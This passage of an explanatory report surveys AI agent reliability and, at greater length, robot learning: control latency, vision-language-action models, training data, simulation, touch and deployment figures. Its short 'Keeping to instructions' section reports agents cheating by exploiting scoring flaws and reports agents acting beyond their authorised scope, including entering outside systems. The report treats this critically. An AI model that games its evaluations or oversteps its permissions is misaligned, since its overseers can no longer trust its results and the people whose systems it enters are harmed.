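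METR's other test measured the cost of research progress using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of effort on each further 1% improvement, most of it on ideas that don't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. With a large budget, people still made more progress for the money, though the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could be used in principle. Newer models may have changed the result.

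### Keeping to instructions

An agent isn't reliable if it finishes a task by a method its user has ruled out. METR encounters this as cheating, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. With GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the problem was so bad that METR couldn't produce a robust horizon at all:

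| How METR treats runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | About 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

Counting the cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone deciding whether to trust the model with a job, because an employee who tampered with a test would get no credit for passing it.

Staying within authorised limits matters even more when an agent has access to real systems. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but in late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions it had permission to use. An agent asked to repair a customer database, for example, doesn't have permission to read the company's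 email, even if a password it needs is there. The problem also occurs outside tests, as in several incidents in 2026 when agents entered outside systems without permission.

More capable agents may be harder to keep within their scope. An agent that has learned to try another way when a step fails can also look for a way around a restriction when the step failed because it lacked permission. Developers therefore have to train an agent to tell an obstacle from a prohibition, and an automatic test that checks only the final result doesn't reward it for doing so.

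OpenAI has since released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*. Even a low rate of violations may be too high when companies run agents on many tasks. If an agent exceeded its scope on one task in 10,000, a company running a million tasks a day would have about a hundred violations daily.

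## Why is acting in the physical world a further problem?

An agent that repairs software can spend ten seconds choosing its next command, because the program doesn't change in the meantime. If it makes a mistake, it can usually restore an earlier version. A robot carrying a glass of water has to react while the water is moving, and it can't undo dropping the glass. A model's success at computer tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well a similar model would control a robot.

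### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but needed a person to move its pieces.

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make us extremely good at both, and we do them without noticing the effort. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, mathematics feels difficult because our brains are bad at it, and it might be easy for a machine without our evolutionary history.

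In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan disputes both the paradox and its explanation. He points out that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but AI researchers rarely discuss such tasks because they are uninteresting. If we leave them out, the remaining tasks will seem to be either hard for people and easy for machines or the reverse. His best counterexample is object recognition. This ability evolved long ago, yet computers got much better at it around 2012, once researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips.

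The paradox is therefore not a general law, but it does describe a real gap. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems in 2026. In the same year, a humanoid robot running Google's Gemini Robotics 2 screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. A simpler explanation than evolution is that people have written down an enormous amount of mathematics, and a program can check a proof, whereas nobody has recorded the muscle commands for screwing in light bulbs. If this explanation is right, the gap could close quickly once such recordings exist. Narayanan warns that assuming robotics will stay hard gives false comfort.

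### Fifty commands a second

A robot repeats four steps. It collects readings from its cameras and joint-angle sensors, then uses them to estimate where its own parts and the surrounding objects are. It calculates how to move, and its motors carry out the movement, which changes the next readings.

Robots doing delicate work often receive 50 commands a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each. A reasoning model that writes 500 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes five seconds to answer, and the robot would need 250 commands in that time. Models built for robots can also be too slow. According to *RoboECC* (2026), they typically produce 3 to 5 outputs a second without optimisation, while real-time control needs more than 30.

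The model is only one source of delay. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured the others by having a robot swing its joints rhythmically in front of a camera, beside a screen that showed the time. By comparing the commands, the pictures and the joint readings, they could work out how late each one was:

| Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|
| From the camera taking a picture to its timestamp | 17.7 ms |
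| From the timestamp to the computer receiving the picture | 32.8 ms |
| Model computing the movements | 61.6 ms |
| From the command to the robot's movement | 15.3 ms |
| **Total** | **127.4 ms** |

The total leaves out time spent on networks and in queues. An object moving at half a metre a second travels more than 6 cm in 127 ms, enough for a gripper to miss it. Even if the model took no time, the robot would still act on a picture about 66 ms old. The joint readings were also about 26 ms late, so the robot's information about its own position didn't exactly match the picture.

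### Blocks of movement and slow planners

The usual way to control a robot with a slow model is to have the model predict many commands at once. The model π0 ("pi-zero"), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, predicts blocks of 50 commands, enough for one second at 50 commands a second. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) report in *π0* that computing a block took 73 ms on a consumer graphics chip. The robot carried out the first 25 commands in half a second, and the model then computed a new block from new pictures, so it had to run only twice a second.

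But the robot doesn't use any new pictures during those 25 commands. By the last command, the picture they were based on is more than half a second old. If a cup slips in the meantime, the gripper may close on air. Shorter blocks of commands would let the robot correct itself sooner, but the model would have to run more often.

In the simplest arrangement, the robot also stops while the model computes. *vla.cpp* (2026) gives the number of commands per second that the robot then carries out:

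$$f = \frac{S}{L + S\,\Delta t}$$

In a test on an industrial arm, each block contained $S = 25$ commands, and each command took $\Delta t = 0.05$ seconds. With a wait of $L = 0.111$ seconds for the next block, the calculated rate is 18.4 commands a second. With a wait of 3.65 seconds, it is 5.1. The measured rates were 17.7 and 5.0.

To avoid these pauses, the model can compute the next block while the robot carries out the current one. But the new block is then based on an old image, and the arm jerks where the two blocks don't line up. Wu and colleagues compared six ways of handling this on a robot that folded clothes. Smoothing the transition worked best among those that required no extra training.

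Another solution is to put a slow planner above a fast controller. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first version of Google DeepMind's robot model, in which a large network in a data centre responded in under 160 ms and a small decoder on the robot turned the result into movements. The whole process took about 250 ms, but each output contained a block of commands, so the robot could still carry out 50 a second.

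The later versions add a planner. Gemini Robotics ER 2 breaks a job into steps and passes each one to a separate movement model. It can think about the next step while the robot carries out the current one, Innovation Post reports. The newest movement model, announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), also works with a planner. It runs on cloud servers, which adds delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

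This division works well when the slow part handles things that don't change quickly. The decision to pack the bread before the grapes remains valid for a minute, but information about the position of a swinging bag is soon out of date. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that the cloud's output describes the scene when the camera took the picture, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts. The fast part therefore needs its own up-to-date information. People have a similar division, since someone who trips starts to recover their balance before deciding to.

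### From a picture to a movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Physical Intelligence built one such model, π0, from PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion weights already trained on images and text from the web. The company added an "action expert", a smaller network with 300 million weights, trained from scratch to produce movements.

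Suppose someone tells the robot to put a cup in a drawer. Two or three cameras each supply a picture, and an image encoder converts each picture into tokens. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) uses a resolution for π0 that gives 256 tokens per picture, or 768 for three cameras. The instruction adds a few more tokens, and the robot's current joint angles are another input. The larger network processes the pictures and the instruction. The action expert then uses attention to draw on the larger network's computations and produces the next 50 commands.

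Such a model learns to recognise a cup and understand the instruction from web data. The first Gemini Robotics model could pick out the sushi when told to "put the Japanese fish delicacy in the lunch-box". It didn't need a demonstration for that phrase, because its language model had already learned what sushi was.

A robot model built on a language model doesn't inherit the movements it needs. Google trained versions of Gemini Robotics on six difficult tasks, such as folding an origami fox, with 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each. Versions first trained on a broad range of other robot tasks succeeded 79% of the time on average, while a version without that earlier training never succeeded at any of the six.

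**Movements as tokens.** Early vision-language-action models wrote movements the same way as words. Their designers cut the range of each movement into steps, typically 256, and gave each step its own token. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers per command, so 50 commands a second require 350 tokens a second. A language model that has to write these one at a time will struggle to keep up. The steps also limit precision. If a joint turns through 180 degrees, each of 256 steps covers 0.7 degrees, which moves the end of a 70 cm arm by nearly 9 mm.

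Compression reduces the number of tokens. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that compresses movements with a mathematical method also used in JPEG images. Most movements are smooth, so a few numbers can describe the overall shape of a curve without the model outputting every point on it.

**Movements by flow matching.** The original π0 doesn't write movement tokens. It starts with a block of random numbers and gradually turns them into a usable movement. During training, the software takes a demonstrated block $A$ and a random block $\varepsilon$, and mixes them:

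$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1 - \tau)\,\varepsilon$$

When $\tau$ is 0 the mixture is entirely random, and when $\tau$ is 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives the mixture, the pictures and the instruction, and learns to output the direction from the random block to the demonstrated one, $A - \varepsilon$. (The paper prints this difference the other way round, which doesn't fit its own rule for producing movements.) When the robot is working, the network starts from a random block and takes ten small steps:

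$$A^{\tau + 0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here $v$ is the direction that the network gives, and $o$ stands for the pictures, instruction and joint angles. For example, if the random starting value for a wrist angle is −10 degrees and the right value is 30 degrees, the direction is 40. Each step adds 4 degrees, so the value reaches 30 after ten steps.

Training a network to output the movement directly can fail because there is often more than one good movement. Suppose a mug is in the way, and half the demonstrators moved the arm 20 cm to the left of the mug and the other half 20 cm to the right. A network that learned the average would send the arm into the mug. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left and others to the right, and hardly any lead to the middle. A model that outputs tokens can also handle this case, because it can give each side a probability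 of 50%.

The ten steps repeat only the action expert's work, which takes 27 of the 73 ms. Wu and colleagues noticed that in π0.5, π0's successor, the direction hardly changes during the early steps and changes most near the end. They replaced the ten steps with two, a long one covering 70% of the way and a short correction. This cut the model's computing time from 61.6 to 22.0 ms with a small loss in performance.

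Flawless demonstrations alone would not teach a robot to recover from mistakes, because they contain hardly any. Black and colleagues first trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of varied data, including clumsy attempts, and then on a smaller set of excellent demonstrations.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in August 2025 that robots lack the data that made language models possible. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot data set he knew of covered about one year.

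Both figures hold up reasonably well. Llama 3.1 trained on about 11 trillion words. At 238 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, and with 8,766 hours in a year, they would take:

$$\frac{11 \times 10^{12}}{238 \times 60 \times 8{,}766} \approx 88{,}000 \text{ years}$$

π0's 10,000 hours come to just over a year. But much larger collections have appeared since Goldberg wrote. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Its successor, GEN-1, followed in spring 2026 and used more than 500,000 hours, as Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* reports. This appears to be the largest figure published in 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi has a model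 whose title, listed by *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), mentions over 100,000 hours.

| Training data | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1's text, read silently | 770 million | 88,000 |
| π0 (2024) | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Over 11 |
| GEN-0 (2025) | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 (2026) | Over 500,000 | Over 57 |

On these figures, the gap has shrunk from a factor of about 77,000 to about 1,500 in 18 months. Goldberg wrote that at existing collection rates a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away, but those rates rose within a year. The figures don't all count the same thing, though: Machine Heart describes GEN-1's data as motion captured from people, which is much easier to collect than recordings of robots.

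Closing the remaining gap by recording people would take 770 million hours, which at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $15 billion in wages alone. The largest technology companies could afford this, but the recordings would also have to cover many objects, rooms and tasks, because a million hours of folding the same towel would be nearly worthless.

The 100,000-year comparison shows how little robot data exists, but nobody knows whether robots need that much. Children learn to use their hands in a few years, and a robot model doesn't have to learn what a towel is if it inherits that from a language model. The variety of the data may also matter more than the number of hours. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, along with much other data. In homes that weren't in its training data, it did about as well as a version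 trained on data from those homes.

In its announcement, Generalist says its measurements can estimate how much more data is needed to reach a given level of performance. This implies that data is still a limit, although a heading in the same announcement says robotics is "no longer limited by data". The measurements show that the model gets predictably better at forecasting the next movement in a recording as training data grows. This is encouraging, but a robot that forecasts movements well can still fail at a task, for example by dropping a plate.

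### Recording people and working robots

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies. The software records video and the exact position of every joint, which is the data a vision-language-action model needs. But every hour of data requires a robot and a skilled operator, and each attempt at a task like folding a towel can take minutes.

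Recording people directly is cheaper because they can hold a gripper or wear sensors while they do ordinary work, without a robot present. But a human hand differs from a robot's, so the model has to learn how one corresponds to the other. According to The Robot Report, Generalist claims that GEN-1 averages a 99% success rate on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, with about one hour of robot data for each task. If independent tests confirm this, it will be strong evidence that most of the learning can come from recordings of people.

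Robots already in commercial use can also supply data. Machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. A few times an hour, a machine drops a package and a person helps out. Waymo's driverless taxis gather data similarly. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel, because the data improves the robots, which then get more work and collect more data.

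To start the flywheel, a company needs a robot that customers will pay for, and purely learned systems have often been too unreliable. Goldberg recommends combining them with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, such as programs that calculate an arm's path from geometry. The Robot Report describes a heated debate between roboticists who agree with him and those who would rather collect more data. Goldberg expects learned systems to win eventually. His company benefits from the combined approach, but the package sorters and taxis are good evidence for it so far.

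### What simulation gets wrong

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time and without breaking any. This works well for walking, flying and even backflips. It has worked much less well for handling objects because, as Goldberg explains, the result of gripping something depends on exactly where the surfaces touch, how far they bend and how rough they are at a microscopic scale. Engineers can't measure all of this, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass. A robot that performs perfectly in simulation may therefore fail with real objects.

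Engineers can prepare a robot for this mismatch by randomly changing friction, weight and size between practice runs in the simulation. The robot then has to learn movements that work across the whole range of conditions, which ideally includes those of the real world. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand finished 60% of the time when the solution took 15 turns, but only 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles. Working out which faces to turn was easy, as Moravec would have predicted, and was done by an ordinary program.

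Newer systems build simulations from real scenes. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of practice episodes from real camera recordings, according to IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*. Google combined these with real demonstrations and says robots then adapted faster to new objects and places. More accurate simulations of a room will help a robot handle unfamiliar layouts and lighting, but a simulated scene can look exactly right and still have the wrong friction.

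### Video and learned world models

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's estimate, and much of it shows people cooking, folding and repairing things. But a video doesn't record the commands that produced the movement or how hard the hand pressed. It is also two-dimensional, and Goldberg doesn't expect computers to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future.

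A learned world model avoids part of this problem because it uses video to learn what tends to happen next, rather than to copy hand movements. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video with parts hidden. The model learned to predict a summary of each hidden part rather than every pixel, since details such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable and rarely matter. Meta then trained it on about 62 hours of video from robot arms, together with the arms' movements, so that it could learn what each action changes.

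To move an object, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It imagines many possible actions and chooses the one that should bring it closest:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \left\lVert P(z, a) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\rVert$$

$z$ is the model's summary of the current picture, $P(z, a)$ is its prediction of the summary after action $a$, and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the summary of the target picture. The robot carries out the best action, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

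Robot arms using V-JEPA 2 picked up objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time in two laboratories whose robots had supplied none of the training data. This is impressive for so little robot data, and it shows that video can replace some of it. But the system took about 16 seconds to choose each action, and a robot like π0's would carry out 800 commands in that time. The tasks were also simple, and their goals had to be given as pictures, so the system couldn't have followed an instruction like "tidy the kitchen".

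### Does dexterity need touch?

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most of these efforts collect the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that human skill depends on touch, which video can't record. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He cites an experiment in which a person took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it, but roughly four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips. She could see as well as before, and her muscles still worked.

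Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers could already record them well. We have had microphones and cameras for over a century, but we have no comparable way to record what a hand feels. Brooks calls the idea of humanoid robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking", as Fortune reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The best reply is that robots already do many things that seem to need touch. People can fold clothes or zip up a bag by teleoperating a robot with simple grippers, often without feeling anything it holds. Vision and joint positions therefore contain enough information for those tasks, so a model could in principle learn them. The first Gemini Robotics model packed a lunch box, which involves sliding bread into a narrow plastic bag, in all 20 of its trials. A camera can also show cloth stretching, and motors give a rough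 indication of force because they draw more current when something resists.

The light bulb task fits Brooks's argument better. Gemini Robotics 2 could unscrew a bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up threads hidden inside the socket, which people do largely by feel. There may be other causes, since a bulb that starts slightly crooked gets harder to turn. Brooks is probably right that robots won't match human hands without touch, but they can do a lot of useful work before then. If touch proves necessary, companies can add sensors, but their existing recordings won't include touch data.

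### Can text teach a machine to predict the physical world?

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it built V-JEPA 2, makes a different objection. He argues that a system trained on text can't learn to predict physical events in enough detail to act, because people don't write those details down. Books rarely describe exactly how a wet towel sags when you lift it by one corner, because readers already know. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He thinks this is possible because the teenager already has a good world model, an internal model that predicts what a car or a pedestrian will do next.

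But robot models no longer learn from text alone, and what they learn from the web seems to help them move. Google trained Gemini Robotics and its own rebuilt version of π0 on the same mix of robot data. Gemini Robotics performed better, including on tasks that depended more on dexterity than on vocabulary, such as wrapping a wire around headphones. Google attributes most of this to the stronger vision-language model inside it. However, the two systems also differed in size and design, and Google was evaluating its own product, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

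Google's origami experiment supports LeCun on the narrower point. A model trained on a large amount of web data, but not on a broad range of robot movements, failed all six tasks. Text and pictures help a robot identify what it should do, but it also needs data on how objects respond to being pushed and gripped.

This leaves open whether that data has to go into a new kind of system. LeCun wants machines to predict the consequences of an action before they choose it, as V-JEPA 2 does. A vision-language-action model like π0 maps images directly to movements, and any information about consequences is implicit in its weights. Predicting consequences should help most in unfamiliar situations, where no demonstration is close enough to copy, but it takes time. Researchers are now combining the two approaches in "world action models". *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* lists several, including one whose title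 raises the question of whether such a model needs to predict the future while it is operating, or whether learning to predict during training is enough.

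## How well do robots built on these models work, and what do they still need?

A world action model came second in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which programs control a robot doing chores in simulated homes. An attempt succeeds only if the robot meets every condition of the chore within a time limit, and a separate score gives partial credit. According to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), the model made microwave popcorn in 90% of attempts in its last round of validation but never succeeded at chopping wood. It earned about half of the partial credit for tidying a living room but never finished the chore.

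Three other papers give overall results for different systems: *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which describes the A²-MEAS system; *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), whose system came ninth; and *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026).

| System | Chores | Attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A²-MEAS | 50 | 500 | 41.4% |
| Ninth-placed entry | 100 | 1,000 | 27.3% |
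| Agent system in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* | 5 | 100 | 37% |
| π0.5 alone, on the same five chores | 5 | 100 | 7% |

The teams calculated these figures themselves, and the organisers rechecked only the top-ranked entries on private versions of the chores. The systems had also trained on demonstrations from the contest. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), about the previous year's winning entry, notes that the 2025 contest moved objects around but didn't test unfamiliar kinds of object or entirely new tasks. Results for the same chore vary a lot between systems. A²-MEAS made popcorn in all 10 of its attempts, while the agent system in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* succeeded in 8 of 20.

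### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

The strongest result from real homes comes from Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company. In September 2026 it published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that had supplied none of the training data. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. In the living room, the robot had up to a minute to put each of 13 to 15 toys in a basket. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a run as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

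The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The margin of error from chance alone is about 5 percentage points either way, or more if some homes were much harder than others. The robot's individual movements must have been considerably more reliable than 56%. If each attempt involved tidying 14 toys with no second tries, a 56% success rate would mean it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time.

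Figure also trained an otherwise identical model without Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That model succeeded only 9% of the time, which is good evidence that recordings of people can prepare a robot for new places. Helix 2.5 also started from random weights, whereas its predecessor started from a vision-language model. So a robot may not need anything from a language model to do a few familiar chores, though it would probably need a language model's knowledge to follow unusual instructions. According to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, Figure says that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Figure would need only ten days to collect as much as GEN-1's half a million hours.

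Figure ran this test itself. The graders worked blind, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. The robot had already practised all three chores elsewhere, so the test covered new homes and objects but no new chores.

### New tasks and outside tests

Physical Intelligence has tested its π0.7 model on chores for which it collected no demonstrations. In the company's *π0.7* (2026), a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it. When the company searched the model's training data, it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, so the appliance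 wasn't completely new to the model.

In the company's own tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training and 60% to 80% of the time on new ones. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports an 80% success rate for this folding task. Expert operators who controlled the same arms remotely did about equally well on their first try. They were also working through a clumsy machine, so the result doesn't mean that the model folds as well as a person.

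Results from outside the company are lower, though they are for an older model. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, apparently in simulation, and it succeeded about 24% of the time on unseen tasks. On tasks it was trained on, its success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 0% for fitting a part onto a square peg.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) is the best attempt so far to compare models independently on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities and institutes compared seven models on the same type of robot arm, in more than 600 episodes. Each evaluator runs two models on the same task and judges which did better, and the models are ranked from these results, much as chess players are rated from individual games. Because evaluators don't all use the same fixed tasks, developers can't easily prepare their models for the evaluation. But buyers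 can't learn from a ranking how often the best model fails.

Google has published less information that a buyer could use. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a humanoid tying knots and sealing a bag with a five-fingered hand. Parada gives no success rates and says that speed and precision still need to improve. The 36% success rate for screwing in a light bulb is a more useful guide than these demonstrations. Gemini Robotics 2.5 came out only in November, probably too recently for anyone to have run independent trials.

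Companies that want a robot for a particular job usually train it for that job rather than rely on it to handle new tasks unaided. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers collect demonstrations, train a model on them, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. One start-up spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of small machine parts. That is quick for an industrial project, but a person could learn the job in minutes.

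### Humanoids in factories, warehouses and homes

About 7,000 humanoid robots were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Research institutions and companies bought many of them for study or to collect training data. Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* reports that factories installed 603,000 ordinary industrial robots that year and now have more than five million.

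Humanoid sales are growing fast. Finance.ua's *В мире за год продали всего 7000 человекоподобных роботов* says Chinese makers shipped more than 19,100 in the first half of 2026, over three times as many as a year earlier. It doesn't give the source of that figure, which may include consumer robots that the federation leaves out. Nobody seems to have counted how many humanoids do useful work every day, but the known deployments are small:

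| Place | What the robots do | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| BMW's plant in South Carolina | Position metal parts for welding | A ten-month pilot in 2025; reportedly 40 newer robots since |
| GXO's warehouses | Planned warehouse work | Up to 1,000 over four years, if trials succeed |
| About a dozen customers of Robot.com | Pack orders and load boxes | Nearly 40 humanoids on wheels (June 2026) |
| Private homes, from 1X | Simple chores, with remote help | Pre-orders; first US deliveries planned for 2026 |

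*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robot moved more than 90,000 parts at BMW in about 1,250 hours. That is one part every 50 seconds for about two-thirds of a full-time working year. This shows that a humanoid can do one repetitive job for months, but BMW also installed extra barriers, and factories have long used simpler robots to load parts. The count of 40 newer robots comes from Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile for investors. The GXO plan, described in Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), is a target, not an order for robots already at work. The Robot.com figure is the company's own, reported in 凤凰网's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026).

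Many commercial robots still rely on remote human help. Weave, a company that folds laundry with Physical Intelligence's models, has remote specialists step in when a robot has trouble, according to Physical Intelligence. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports the company's figure that such a robot ran by itself 92% of the time. At that rate, a robot would need about 38 minutes of help in an eight-hour day. One person could look after at most 12 robots, and fewer in practice, because two robots may need help at once.

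1X offers its home robot, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and owners can schedule a remote expert for chores the robot can't do. If the expert's time costs $15 an hour, one hour a day comes to about $450 a month, nearly as much as the subscription. Remote help also lets a stranger see inside the customer's home.

### How reliable must a household robot be?

Suppose a robot does 50 small tasks a day, such as putting away a plate or picking up a sock. The average number of failures depends on its success rate:

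| Success per task | Failures a day | One failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 10 hours |
| 99% | 0.5 | 2 days |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 20 days |
| 99.93% | 0.033 | 30 days |

At 1,500 tasks in thirty days, one failure a month means a success rate of $1 - 1/1{,}500$, or about 99.93%. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time fails 75 times as often. The acceptable failure rate depends on what goes wrong. An owner may not mind if the robot leaves a sock on the floor every day, but wouldn't accept a broken glass every day or a pan left on a lit stove once a year.

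A physical failure usually does more harm than a wrong sentence, which a reader can delete. The robot may break things, damage itself, block a doorway until somebody moves it, or hurt a visitor who never chose to use it.

Proving that a robot is reliable takes many trials. If its true failure rate were one in 1,500, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 4,500 tasks in a row without a failure:

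$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1{,}500}\right)^{4{,}500} \approx 0.05$$

A robot would therefore have to complete roughly 4,500 tasks without a failure before a company could be confident that it fails less often than that. Figure's 420 attempts are enough to measure a 56% success rate, but even if all of them had succeeded, they would have been too few to establish a 99.93% success rate.

### What driverless cars needed

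Driverless cars show how long it can take to get from a machine that works most of the time to one that works without a driver. In 1995, a van built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a 2,800-mile trip across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. In 2004, no vehicle finished a desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the best covered less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished the next year. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, and in 2015 the project carried its first passenger on public roads without a driver. In 2020, 25 years after the van's trip, Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

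Waymo's driverless cars now have good safety results. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but the study passed peer review and the company has to report its crashes to regulators. The distance is too short to show much about deaths, because American drivers average roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or fewer than one over the same distance.

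Waymo's cars still depend on detailed maps made in advance and on staff who respond when a car requests help deciding what to do. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. So many cars sent confirmation requests at once that the requests piled up, and some cars stopped in the road.

Household robots might progress faster than driverless cars did. They can move slowly, and they can usually stop if they are unsure, whereas stopping on a motorway is dangerous. Their developers also start with neural networks that didn't exist in 2004. A robot can map a single home in an afternoon, and a household might accept some failures that would be unacceptable on a road.

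In other ways the household robot's job is harder. It has to handle thousands of different objects, while a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything. Kitchens also lack the lanes, signs and rules that drivers are supposed to follow. Engineers working on self-driving cars could start with a car that was already cheap and durable, but no comparable robot hand exists. A taxi can earn money for most of the day, which helps pay for its sensors and remote staff, whereas a robot that works for one household may be idle for 20 hours a day.

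For these reasons, the 25-year history of driverless cars isn't a forecast for robots, but it does show that a machine can work 98% of the time and still be far from a product people can use without supervision.

### Hands, batteries and falling over

**Hands and touch.** The hand in Google's demonstration can move in 22 independent ways, not far short of a human hand, but robots also need a sense of touch. Human skin feels pressure, stretching and slipping, and it repairs itself. Companies have begun to add touch sensors. Figure's newest robot has them in its fingertips, along with cameras in its palms, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. The sensors have to survive hot pans and thousands of knocks.

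**Batteries.** Figure says the 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery in its latest robot lasts about five hours and charges at 2 kilowatts. A full charge takes at least 70 minutes, so the robot can work for about four-fifths of the day. A factory that runs around the clock would need five robots for every four positions, or swappable batteries. A bigger battery would last longer but make the robot heavier and more dangerous when it falls. Better software can save some energy by avoiding wasted movement, but it can't increase the battery's capacity.

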